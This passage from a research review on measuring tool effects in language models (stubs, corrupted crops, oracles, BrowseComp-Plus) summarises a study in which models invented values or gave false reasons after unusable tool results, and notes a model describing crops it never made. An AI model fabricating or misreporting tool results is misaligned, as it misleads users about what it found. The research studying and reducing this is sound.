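| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

On HotpotQA, the net loss in accuracy is small for every model, and each component of it is also small for the two larger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mistakes do less harm on this task. A model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or from memory, whereas one wrong step ruins a chain of arithmetic. The models also had the same passages in the run without tools, so searching them could add little. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since the 1,785 answers per run come from only 357 separate questions. Qwen3-4B's larger loss from the protocol may be partly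 due to scoring, because its answers had to match the reference exactly, while the larger models' answers only had to contain it.

The losses also appear on the clean problems, so the distracting sentences matter less than the paper suggests when it presents the losses as a weakness of tool use under misleading context. On the clean problems, Qwen3-4B scored 91.00%, 85.80%, 34.40% and 51.20% in the four runs, a net loss of 39.80 points, larger than its average loss over all five versions. The other two models also had slightly larger net losses on the clean problems than on average.

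The choice of models and tool limits the result more. All three models date from 2025, and none is a large frontier model. Models that solve 85% to 91% of the problems unaided also have little to gain from a calculator. These results don't rule out a large benefit for a stronger model that uses a code interpreter on harder problems, as o3 did on competition mathematics.

### Capability overlap

To explain why the calculator's gains did not outweigh the losses from using it, Zhang and colleagues examined the items that a model got right with the working calculator and wrong with the no-op one. Capability overlap is the share of these items that the model also got right by plain reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the working calculator helped with 673 items, and the model had solved 603 of them without any tool, an overlap of 89.6%. By this measure, only 70 items needed the calculator. The overlap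 was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Most of the overlap would be expected by chance, because Qwen3-4B solves 85.4% of all the items by plain reasoning. A random draw of 673 items would contain about 575 that it could solve, only slightly fewer than the observed 603. On GSM8K, the measure therefore mostly reflects how good the models already are at these problems.

The overlap also depends on how the stub affects the model. If an empty result confuses the model, the model will fail many problems it could otherwise solve, and each of these will count as helped once the calculator works. This inflates both the number of helped items and the share the model could have solved anyway. Both are lower when the stub does little harm. On HotpotQA, the two larger models failed fewer than one item in five with the no-op tools, so the failures were probably the harder questions. The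 overlap was 67.2% for Qwen3-32B (39 of 58 items) and 56.1% for GPT-4.1-mini (32 of 57).

Comparing the working calculator directly with plain reasoning avoids the need for the stub. Qwen3-4B failed 364 of the 2,500 GSM8K items by plain reasoning. Based on the published shares, it solved about 117 of these with the calculator but failed about 951 that it had solved without it. Using the calculator led to about eight times as many new errors as new correct answers.

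### Whether an empty tool is neutral

Attributing the 54-point drop to the protocol assumes that a no-op tool adds only the ordinary burden of making calls. But the no-op tool could also mislead the model or use up its turns, and the drop would then overstate how much the interface lowers performance when the tool works.

Wasted turns explain little of Qwen3-4B's poor performance with the no-op calculator. The model averaged 1.22 calls per problem, compared with 1.41 with the working calculator, so it didn't keep retrying the tool. It typically called once, received nothing useful and then gave an answer, which was usually wrong.

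The prompt is a likelier explanation. It includes instructions to use the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head", so a model that follows them has no permitted way to solve the problem when the calculator returns nothing. The prompt also requires the final answer before a brief explanation, whereas the plain reasoning prompt requires the working first and the answer last. The no-op run therefore combines the burden of making a call with a ban on mental arithmetic. With a different prompt, the same stub might reduce performance much less.

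Two other results from the same study also suggest that the 54-point loss is not a fixed consequence of calling tools. When the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model asked, Qwen3-4B scored 89.20% through the same interface. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide, when the model was about to answer, whether to send it back for another call. Combined with prompts to reason in words before calling again, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on held-out problems from 50.64% to 74.88% with the same calculator. That closed about three quarters of the gap to plain reasoning, but for Qwen3-32B the method closed less than a quarter.

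Access to a tool can make a model do worse even when the tool works. Qwen3-4B did worse with the working calculator than without it, and neither run used a stub. In 58% of its wrong answers with the working calculator, it had made too few successful calls to complete the calculation. The no-op run was meant to measure this kind of loss in performance, but it doesn't separate the loss from the effect of the model's reaction to an empty result.

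That reaction depends heavily on what the stub returns. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool and then gave it an unusable result. The questions asked for values in fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance, so the model had no other way to find them. The experimenters counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value that the result could not support, or declined to answer and gave a false reason. The figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to base its answer on what the tool returned. The first row combines two types of failure and covers 172 questions, while each of the other rows covers 86.

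| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error status (server error or timeout) | 0.0% |
| A success status, no data | 8.1% |
| A success status, corrupted value | 23.3% |
| A success status, redacted value | 45.3% |

None of these results contains the requested value, so all of them would serve as no-op outputs. But the model always reported the failure when the tool's output explicitly indicated it, and misreported nearly half the time when a redaction label replaced the value. Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had worked cut the overall misreporting rate from 14.10% to 0.87%.

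A benchmark that scores only final answers marks a model wrong whether it invents a number or reports that the calculator is broken, and gives the point only if the model works out the answer itself. Sethi and colleagues could not measure how often models work out the answer themselves, because their questions could not be answered without the tool. Repeating the GSM8K chain with several stubs, from a clear error message to a success message with no output, would show how much of the 54 points comes from the choice of stub.

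Even a perfectly chosen stub would measure the interface's effect only when the output is empty. The interface can be present or absent and the output useful or missing, which makes four combinations, like the four runs with two models and one tool. The chain covers all but the one with useful output and no interface, in which the experimenter runs the calculator and pastes the results into the prompt. Subtracting that score from the score with the working calculator would give the interface's effect when the output is useful. If the interface lowers the score less in this case than with a stub, as the 89.20% with correct answers suggests it may, then the effects attributed to the interface and to the output depend on which the experimenter adds first.

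### Showing the description but forbidding execution

In schema-only runs, the tool returns nothing, so experimenters don't have to choose a stub. Ma and colleagues ran them on their two vision-language models before the training described earlier, using the same crop-and-zoom tool and six benchmarks.

| | No tool | Description only | Working tool | Gain over no tool | Gain over description only |
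|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4% | 42.6% | 42.2% | −6.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0% | 40.0% | 61.2% | +8.2 | +21.2 |

For Qwen3-VL, the working zoom tool adds 8.2 points over the run without a tool and 21.2 points over the run with only the tool's description. The two gains differ even more on VStar, a test of finding small details in large images. The model scored 82.7% there without the tool, 57.1% with only the description and 90.1% with the working tool, so the gain is 7.4 points over the first run and 33.0 over the second.

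Ma and colleagues argue that the schema-only run is a poor reference. It keeps the prompt the same as in the run with the tool, but it creates an artificial situation in which the model is told about a tool and then forbidden to use it. A gain measured against this run includes the model's recovery from a handicap that the experimenters created. Ma and colleagues therefore use the run without a tool as the reference for their main results.

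In ordinary runs, where the tool worked, Qwen3-VL's schema harm (answers lost without a call) was only about one point. The description alone therefore did little harm, and much of the 13-point drop in the schema-only run probably comes from tasks on which the model would normally have zoomed. Qwen3-VL had already trained with this tool, so it may have relied on a call it could no longer make. If a model writes a forbidden call and stops there, the attempt contains no answer and counts as wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that calls the tool on most tasks has few chances to lose an answer without calling it.

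The schema-only run is more informative for Qwen2.5-VL. Nearly all of the model's loss with the tool also appeared when it had only the tool's description, and allowing it to zoom changed the average score by only 0.4 points. A developer could reasonably suspect the description before the quality of the crops. The results varied between benchmarks, though. On the easy set of VisualProbe, which also tests fine detail, the description lowered accuracy from 39.0% to 24.8%, and the working tool lowered it further to 21.3%.

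So Ma and colleagues are right about which reference to use for measuring how much access to a tool adds. The schema-only run is still a useful diagnostic alongside the other two, particularly for a model that hasn't learned to depend on the tool. It also gives a rough idea of what would happen if a deployed tool stopped working but its description stayed in the prompt.

### What a better placebo would need

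A model can often tell an empty tool result from a real one because it reads the output, whereas a placebo in a drug trial works because patients can't tell it from the drug. A stub that returned plausible numbers would hide the difference but would then test how the model handles false information. No stub can therefore fully isolate the burden of making a call, though some come closer than others.

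The prompt should be identical in the no-op and working runs, including the wording and position of the tool's description. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called its tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of attempts at graph tasks, depending on which of three descriptions of the tool it was given. Moving the description into the system turn, the part of the prompt that holds standing instructions, changed each model's highest call rate by between 24 and 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B's call rate on the graph tasks varied by 99 points across wordings of the prompt, but did not vary once every wording ended with the same sentence. If the no-op run used even a slightly different prompt, the model could call the tool more or less often, and the experimenter would mistake that change for an effect of the output.

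Both prompts should also let the model answer by its own reasoning if a call fails, and the stub should return a clear failure message. This removes the conflict in the GSM8K prompt, but a model that knows the tool is broken may stop calling it, and the run then captures less of the ordinary work of making calls. The stub could instead return something true that adds no information. A calculator could repeat the expression without evaluating it, a search tool could return a passage already in the prompt, and a zoom tool could return the whole image at its original size. The model might still treat such a result as a failure, so experimenters would need to report how often it retried, gave up or worked out the answer itself.

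Experimenters can also keep a working tool and ask questions it can't help with, as Paturi and colleagues did with their weather tool and general-knowledge questions. The model then receives no false or broken output, so any loss in performance must come from having the tool available. But this measures the loss only on questions where the best policy is to ignore the tool, so it can't show how much making a necessary call hurts performance.

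Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, used a placebo and disclosed it to the model. The task was to recover a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, the model received all the earlier terms and 32 rows of binary data, and had to pick which three of twelve variables made up the next term. A random guess had a 1 in 220 chance of being right. The models could write and run code. After a model had solved the step with 31 earlier terms, the researchers kept the whole conversation, including the successful program and its output, but told the model that it could no longer run code. They then gave it data for the next step and allowed one answer and three revisions.

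This control removes the tool's output but keeps the earlier exchange, a working program to imitate and several chances to reconsider. Over 500 trials per model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 fell from 0.2% accuracy on its first answer to 0% after revision, and the 30-billion-parameter version stayed at 0.4%. Both results are about what guessing would give. Accuracy should have stayed high if the parts that were kept had produced the gain, so the benefit on this task came from running the code.

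However, the experiment can't show whether the tool interface itself lowers scores, because models that had no tool from the start also scored near chance at this depth, too close to zero for a drop to show. For the same reason, the choice of reference run makes little difference here. With 255 earlier terms, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of 100 problems without tools and 49 of 50 with code execution, so any reference run that scores no higher than guessing would give nearly the same tool effect.

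## Returning wrong or degraded tool outputs

A degraded tool might return an enlarged patch of sky when the model asks to enlarge a street sign. If the model still gives the same answer, that answer can't have come from the enlarged sign. Unlike the empty result of a no-op tool, the patch of sky looks like normal output.

An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the tool's output, but the model may still use that output when it is good. For example, it might read a street sign from an enlarged image when it has one, and from the original picture when it doesn't.

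### A causal graph of a tool call

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied models that answer questions about images with a crop-and-zoom tool. They drew a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with the image and question at one end and the answer at the other. Three kinds of path connect them:

- The direct path runs from the image and question to the answer, without the tool.
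- The observation path runs from the call to the returned crop and from the crop to the answer.
- The shortcut runs from the call to the answer, whatever the crop contains. For example, writing a request to zoom in on "the red car" may make a model surer that the car is red.

Removing the tool removes both the observation path and the shortcut, so the tool effect can't show which of them helped. Replacing the crop that the tool returns keeps the call and changes only its output.

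The total effect of a call is the difference in the result between making the call and not making it, through every path. The indirect effect is the part that travels through the output. If *Y*(*t*, *o*) is the result when the model takes action *t* and receives output *o*, and *O*(*t*) is the output that action *t* produces, the indirect effect of making a call (1) instead of not making one (0) is

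E[*Y*(0, *O*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *O*(0))].

The first term literally describes a run in which the experimenter pastes the crop into the prompt and the model calls no tool. Wang and colleagues instead have the model call the tool in both runs, and compare returning the real crop with returning an irrelevant one. The two approaches give the same figure only if making the call doesn't change how the model uses the crop.

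### Removal and corruption on the same questions

Wang and colleagues tested six open models at three levels. For the whole policy, they compared each model with and without the tool. For the trajectory (one complete attempt at a question), they let the model call the tool as usual but replaced every crop with a same-shaped crop from a random place in the same image. For the single step, they replaced one crop and kept everything before it fixed.

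The results below are for V\* (also written VStar), a 191-question test of small details in large images. Each model could make at most 12 tool calls per question.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Tool effect | Effect of corruption | Calls per question, real → random | Runs reaching the call limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0.0 | +0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0% |
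| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | +3.6 | −2.1 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | +3.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | +5.5 | −64.2 | 2.1 → 9.1 | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | +6.9 | −60.7 | 1.1 → 6.5 | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | +4.4 | −48.2 | 1.1 → 6.5 | 50.3% |

Mini-o3 scores 82.3% without crops and 5.5 points higher with them. Replacing the real crops with random ones lowers the score by 64.2 points. Only 5.5 points of that loss come from losing the benefit of real crops. The other 58.7 points are how far random crops push the model below its score with no tool. Treating the whole loss as the tool's contribution would wrongly credit the crops with nearly three quarters of the model's correct answers.

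Corrupting a tool's output can lower the score a great deal even when the tool itself does harm. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a larger test with 1,919 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 54.7% without the zoom tool and 51.0% with it. Random crops lowered its score to 29.7%, so its answers depended heavily on the crops even though zooming made them slightly worse on balance.

The discrepancy is reversed for Thyme, which gains 3.0 points from the tool and keeps 2.0 of them when the crops are random. Most of the gain therefore seems unrelated to what the crops show. This is because Thyme, which crops by writing Python code, made about one call for every ten questions, so most questions had no crop to corrupt. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, read Thyme's attempts and likewise found that fewer than 10% called a visual tool, and that the model often reasoned about a "cropped image" it had never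 made.

The rest of Thyme's gain probably comes from the prompt. Each model got the prompt from its official release when it had the tool, and a generic instruction to reason step by step when it didn't. Thyme may do better with the prompt its developers designed for it. On V\* the gain is only about six questions and could be luck, but on MME-RealWorld-Lite Thyme gained 6.3 points with the tool and another point when the crops were random.

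Thyme's small loss therefore can't show whether it would use a crop if it had one. DeepEyes made about one call per question and still lost nothing, which is much better evidence that the content of its crops rarely affects its score. Reports of corruption tests should include how often the model called the tool.

### Repeated calls and missing answers

The three models with large losses all call the tool again when a crop looks wrong. In one example, Mini-o3 asked to see a glove, noted that the crop missed it, and chose a new region. Retrying is a sensible response to a bad crop, but it could not succeed here because every further call returned another random crop. Mini-o3's average rose from 2.1 to 9.1 calls per question. Most runs reached the limit of 12 calls, and the scoring counted any run without an answer as wrong.

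The corruption test therefore measures both how much a model depends on the tool's output and how it reacts when that output is bad. It can even favour a model that ignores the output. When DeepEyes received an image of pure noise instead of the glove, it wrote that the glove was "indeed" made of a material resembling rubber and still answered correctly.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a forced-answer rule to find out how much of the loss came from missing answers. When a model reached the limit, they told it to answer immediately without making any more calls.

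| Model | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | No tool | Real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 23.6% | 36.6% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.4% | 73.0% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38.2% | 69.6% | 82.0% | 86.4% |

Forcing an answer recovered about 70% of the loss for Qwen3-VL-8B and 65% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only 20% for Mini-o3. Wang and colleagues interpret the remaining losses of 16.8 to 51.2 points as a sign that the models had lost useful visual evidence, though they say other reactions may contribute.

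Their own no-tool runs suggest that those other reactions matter more. A model without the tool also has no crops, yet Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% that way, 11.2 points above its forced-answer score, and Mini-o3 scored 45.7 points above its own. The absence of good crops can't explain these gaps. More likely causes are the irrelevant images that had accumulated in the context, the reasoning the model had built on them, and the interruption in the middle of a search. The no-tool runs used a different prompt, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference is unlikely to account for 45.7 points.

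Chance doesn't explain the large losses either. Wang and colleagues ran the random-crop test three times with different random seeds. Mini-o3 scored between 22.5% and 24.6%, Qwen3-VL-8B between 28.8% and 36.1%, and Qwen3-VL-4B between 38.2% and 46.1%.

They also considered replaying each original attempt with different images in it, which would prevent repeated calls altogether. They rejected this design because the model wrote its later reasoning after seeing the real crops, so the replayed text would still contain information from them. Replaying only the coordinates of the crops would avoid this leak, but the model could not choose its next call based on what it saw.

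### One crop at a time

The step-level test avoids both problems by stopping the attempt right after one call. Wang and colleagues keep everything the model has written, add the marker that introduces a final answer, and read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters as its next token. They rescale these to add up to 1 and compute the probability gap *g*, which is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. The gap ranges from −1, when all the probability is on one wrong option, to 1, when it is all on the correct one.

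They take this reading before the call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a random crop, averaging the last over three random crops. The Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG, is the difference between the two changes:

VEG = (*g*<sub>real</sub> − *g*<sub>before</sub>) − (*g*<sub>random</sub> − *g*<sub>before</sub>) = *g*<sub>real</sub> − *g*<sub>random</sub>.

Suppose the gap is 0.20 before a call, 0.80 after the real crop and 0.35 after a random one. The call and the real crop together added 0.60. The call and a random crop would have added 0.15, so the content of the real crop accounts for the other 0.45. The text before the crop is identical in both versions, so the 0.45 doesn't include any effect of making the call.

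| Average per call on V\* | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in gap after the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Change in gap after a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Visual Evidence Gain | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with a VEG within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls made when the gap already exceeded 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |

For DeepEyes, a random crop produces 87% of the change that a real crop does. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut from the call to the answer. Some of the change may come from the method, because the reading before the call interrupts the model when it is about to write a tool call, while the later readings are taken when it would normally answer. The VEG avoids this problem because both of its readings come after the call.

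A VEG near zero can mean that the crop was useless or that the model already knew the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when its gap was already above 0.95, which left the crop almost no room to help. On its other calls, VEG averaged 0.55. In attempts that ended with a wrong answer, VEG averaged −0.20, so the real crops pushed the model further from the right answer than random crops would have.

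The VEG also explains the size of Qwen3-VL-8B's loss in the trajectory-level test. A random crop changes the model's immediate preference among the answers by only 0.001 on average, yet random crops throughout an attempt cut its accuracy from 91.1% to 30.4%. On many questions, the model evidently favours the right answer after a bad crop but requests another crop instead of answering. The forced-answer rule recovered most of the loss, which is consistent with this explanation.

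Wang and colleagues used these readings to sort attempts into four groups and divide the tool effect among them. In the first group, the model made no calls. In the second, "Calling Without Looking", the model was already sure before its first call, or no crop reached a VEG of 0.01. In the third, "Looking Without Planning", some crop helped, but the model kept calling after it was sure, or reached the limit. The remaining attempts are "Calibrated". The tool effect is the sum of *f*Δ over the groups, where *f* is a group's share of attempts and Δ is its average difference in accuracy between the runs with and without the tool.

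For Qwen3-VL-8B, the Calibrated group made up 20.9% of the attempts, about 40 questions, and contributed 7.6 points. The total tool effect was smaller, at 6.9 points, because the other groups together had a slightly negative effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that a small share of well-judged attempts produces the gain, while most calls are unused or badly timed. The pattern is much weaker for Mini-o3, whose Calibrated group made up 45.0% of the attempts and contributed 3.3 of 5.5 points.

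Some of this concentration comes from how the groups are defined. An attempt counts as Calibrated only if a crop moved the model towards the correct answer, so that group was bound to contain most of the questions on which the tool helped. This problem has less effect on the finding that 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts fell under Calling Without Looking, because the model was already sure in most of them. In such attempts by three of the models, the reasoning before the call already contained the final answer 58% of the time, compared with 28% for the Calibrated group.

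Other measures compare a model's answer before and after a tool call, without a random crop. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to use image tools, rewards a call that turns a wrong answer right and penalises one that turns a right answer wrong. The paper notes that this difference reflects both the new image and the further reasoning it prompts. The measure is appropriate for teaching a model when to call a tool, but it can't show that the image's content caused the change in the answer.

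### Random crops, noise and blank images

How much a model seems to depend on a tool also varies with what replaces the tool's output. Wang and colleagues repeated their V\* test with images of random coloured pixels and with plain black images. DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Thyme lost at most 2.6 points with either replacement. The other three models lost the following, in percentage points.

| Model | Random crop | Noise | Blank |
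|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7 | 62.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.2 | 37.7 | 32.5 |

A blank image hurt Qwen3-VL-8B's performance less than half as much as a random crop. In one attempt, the model apologised for a technical problem with the display and answered from the original image. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models detect corrupted images but are misled by realistic ones. That explanation fits the results for the blank image and the random crop, but not for noise, which looks nothing like a photograph and hurt Qwen3-VL-8B's performance as much as the random crop did. The blank image hurt Mini-o3's performance the most of the three.

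Hou and colleagues ran a similar test on V\* but counted how often the models' behaviour changed instead of measuring accuracy. They compared Pixel Reasoner and DeepEyes with their own model, CodeV, whose training rewarded crops that showed something relevant to the question. They masked the returned image, replaced it with noise or with a random crop that didn't overlap the original, or removed it. The figures are the percentage of questions on which each part of the attempt changed.

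| Model | What changed | Masked | Noise | Random crop | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Reasoning | 5.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepEyes | Later calls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepEyes | Answer | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Reasoning | 39.7 | 28.7 | 28.3 | 16.8 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Later calls | 18.3 | 17.3 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Answer | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
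| CodeV | Reasoning | 85.9 | 90.1 | 82.7 | 79.2 |
| CodeV | Later calls | 48.9 | 50.8 | 44.5 | 24.1 |
| CodeV | Answer | 9.6 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 8.4 |

CodeV's reasoning and later calls clearly respond to what the tool returns, but more than 90% of its answers stayed the same however Hou and colleagues altered the images. They report that the model often switched to another line of reasoning, such as working from text alone, and reached the same answer. DeepEyes kept about 95% of its answers, and its reasoning hardly changed. An unchanged answer can therefore come from a model that found another way to reach it or from one that never used the crop, and we can tell which only by checking the model's reasoning and later calls.

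Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tool outputs. Its reasoning is stronger evidence for this than its answers are. Out of 191 answers, CodeV changed between four and eight more than DeepEyes did under each kind of corruption. The comparison also has no repeat run with uncorrupted images, so some of the changes might be ordinary variation between attempts.

The same study shows that checking whether a crop contains the right object isn't enough to tell whether the model needed the crop. A GPT-4o judge found the object in at least one crop for 57% of the questions that DeepEyes answered correctly. Replacing the crops changed only about 5% of its answers, so the model often had a relevant crop that it didn't need.

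Counting changed answers can also detect effects that don't show up in accuracy. DeepEyes changed 5.2% of its answers when it received random crops, yet its accuracy changed by half a point in Wang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different settings, but the figures are compatible if about as many answers became right as became wrong.

### Plausible false outputs

A black image is obviously a fault, but a search result with the wrong date or a sum that is off by ten carries no error signal. *Tools Fail* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls such errors "silent". *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a later study of faults in tool-using agents, reports that models in Sun and colleagues' tests often accepted wrong results from a deliberately faulty calculator, though a short disclaimer in the prompt helped them notice the errors.

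A false output tests whether the model used the tool's result better than a useless output does. If the tool returns a specific wrong value and that value appears in the answer, the model almost certainly took it from the tool. Repeated calls or confusion could also lower accuracy, but they would not reproduce the planted value.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, counted how often 14 models adopted corrupted results from a web search, a code executor and a second language model acting as an assistant. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. Some models adopted a result even after questioning it or stating the correct answer in their reasoning. Prompting the models to verify results lowered adoption for all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the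 results were correct.

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how a model responds when a tool directly contradicts its own view of an image. They chose photographs in which human annotators had marked an object as present. They replaced an object detector's output with a message saying that the detector had either found the object with high confidence or found nothing. They then asked the model whether the object was visible and measured the probability it gave to "yes".

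| Prompt | Message: object found | Message: nothing found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Told to distrust tools that contradict the image | 0.991 | 0.461 |

The image was the same in both columns, so the message alone moved the probability by 0.85. The sceptical prompt reduced the effect, but "no" was still the more likely answer. Liu and colleagues describe this as the collapse of a correct visual belief. Their experiment shows that the message controls the answer, but every condition included a message, so it doesn't show how the model would have answered from the image alone. If an object was small or half hidden, the model may have answered "yes" only because the detector reported it.

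Real tool errors overturned far fewer answers than the planted messages did. Liu and colleagues also examined a sample of ordinary calls to tools for reading text, detecting objects and similar tasks. In 309 cases, the model favoured the right answer before the call and the tool then returned something wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them, or 13.9%. The figure is rough because a model judged whether the tool outputs were correct, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the sample. The difference is still plausible, because the planted message directly answered the question the model was about to face, while an ordinary error may concern only part of the evidence.

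The damage also depends on which value is false. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 50 customer-service tasks at a simulated shop, running each task separately with each of two faults. When the tool returned an impossible order status, the model completed 6 of the 50 tasks. When it returned a payment that didn't match the total for the items, the model completed 35. A single figure for how much this model depends on the shop's database would be meaningless without the name of the field that was wrong.

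Their experiments also show how much performance a model can lose by not knowing what to do next. In a set of multi-step tasks with silent faults, four models completed 10.9% of their attempts. A monitor that flagged suspicious results and listed other tools the model could try raised this to 28.1%. In a separate test, the same warning without the list of tools did no better than no warning. The tools' output was equally wrong in every condition, so the size of the loss depends partly on what the harness offers the model when a result looks wrong.

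A false output can also affect a model's work without changing the final score. When Panthi and Abdelfattah injected faults modelled on real incidents, the corrupted value spread to later steps in about one in five of the attempts where they could trace it. About two thirds of those attempts still passed. For example, a model can write the wrong delivery date in a message but still complete the order that the benchmark checks.

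Panthi and Abdelfattah changed only the text that the model saw and left the underlying database correct. This is good practice because the scoring then reflects the true state of the task. It also avoids the difficulty of locating naturally occurring faults. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, points out that a silent failure can arise in the agent, the connecting software or the tool, so investigators can't always blame the tool.

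### Degrading the output by degrees

Wang and colleagues either left all the crops intact or replaced all of them. A dose-response experiment also tests intermediate levels of degradation, running the same tasks at each level and plotting the score against the level. It helps to add the score without the tool as a horizontal line, because the curve crosses that line at the level of degradation beyond which the model would do better without the tool.

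In one version, the dose is the share of questions on which every output is bad. The expected curve is then a straight line between the two ends, so the existing results already determine the crossing point:

*p*\* = (score with real outputs − score with no tool) ÷ (score with real outputs − score with bad outputs).

On V\*, Mini-o3 would do better without the tool if every crop were random on more than about 9% of questions (5.5 ÷ 64.2). The figure for Qwen3-VL-8B is about 11%. Thyme has no such threshold, because it scored higher with random crops than without the tool.

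Corrupting each call separately with a given probability is more informative, because a second call may then succeed. At a rate of 10%, a model that asks again after a bad crop would usually get a good one, and its score should stay above the straight line. A model that accepts whatever it receives gains nothing from the chance to retry. The height of the curve above the line therefore measures how well a model recovers from bad output, an ability that the test with only random crops penalizes.

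The dose can also be the size of the error. An experimenter can shift a crop by a tenth of its width or by half, or make a number wrong by 1% or by a factor of ten. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, takes other kinds of plausible wrong values from earlier lists of data errors, such as an out-of-date record or an item that closely resembles the right one. The score may not fall steadily as the error grows. A price that is 1% too high may do no harm, and a price of minus ten dollars may prompt the model to check it, but the model may use a price that is 30% too high without checking. Qwen3-VL-8B's results hint at such a pattern, since it did much better with blank images, which contain no information, than with random crops.

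Comparing the curves of several models can show whether the best model stays the best as its tools get worse. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) adds controlled noise to users' requests and tool outputs in existing benchmarks, and reports that general reasoning ability and robustness to noise are not strongly correlated. A ranking measured with perfectly reliable tools may therefore not hold with the tools people actually use.

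## Replacing the tool with a perfect one

Suppose a model with a search engine answers 35% of questions correctly, and 90% when an oracle, which is always correct, supplies the right pages instead. The errors on the remaining 10% of questions can't come from bad search results, so they must come from the model or from something else the experimenter left unchanged, such as the prompt or the marking. The 55-point gain measures the tool's faults only if the oracle replaced nothing but the tool, and many oracles also do work that the model did before.

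### How much work the oracle takes over

Take a question that asks how many years passed between the founding of two universities. The model has to look up both dates and subtract one from the other. An experimenter could supply any of three things:

- A call oracle returns the correct result for whatever call the model made. If the model asks when the first university opened, it gets the right date, but it still has to think of the second search.
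- An evidence oracle puts the pages with both dates in the prompt. The model doesn't search, and only has to read and subtract.
- An answer oracle returns the number of years. The model only has to report it.

If *A* is accuracy as a fraction, the errors with the real tool are the sum of four parts:

1 − *A*(real) = [*A*(call) − *A*(real)] + [*A*(evidence) − *A*(call)] + [*A*(answer) − *A*(evidence)] + [1 − *A*(answer)].

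Roughly, losses come from wrong tool outputs, poorly chosen calls, faulty reading and reasoning, and failure to report an answer already supplied. Only the loss from wrong outputs is clearly due to the tool. An experiment that goes straight from the real tool to an evidence oracle combines that loss with the loss from poorly chosen calls.

An ordinary calculator is already a call oracle for arithmetic, since it gives the right result for any valid expression. A call oracle for search is hard to build, because someone has to decide what a perfect engine would return for a vague query.

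### BrowseComp-Plus

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for testing models and search engines separately. It builds on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. Live search results change over time, so experimenters can't repeat a test exactly or know which pages a model could have found. BrowseComp-Plus therefore replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

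OpenAI's o3 received each question with its answer and searched for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the results and adding to them. This left 830 questions with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, of which 2.9 contain the answer itself ("gold" documents). Most of the documents that aren't evidence are distractors that came up in searches for parts of the questions.

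Chen and colleagues then paired models with retrievers, the programs that choose documents for a query. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and Qwen3-Embed-8B is a neural network that compares meanings. Each search returned five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens. They also tested two models with an evidence oracle, which put all the evidence documents in the prompt.

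| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embed-8B | Evidence oracle | Searches per question, BM25 / Qwen3-Embed-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
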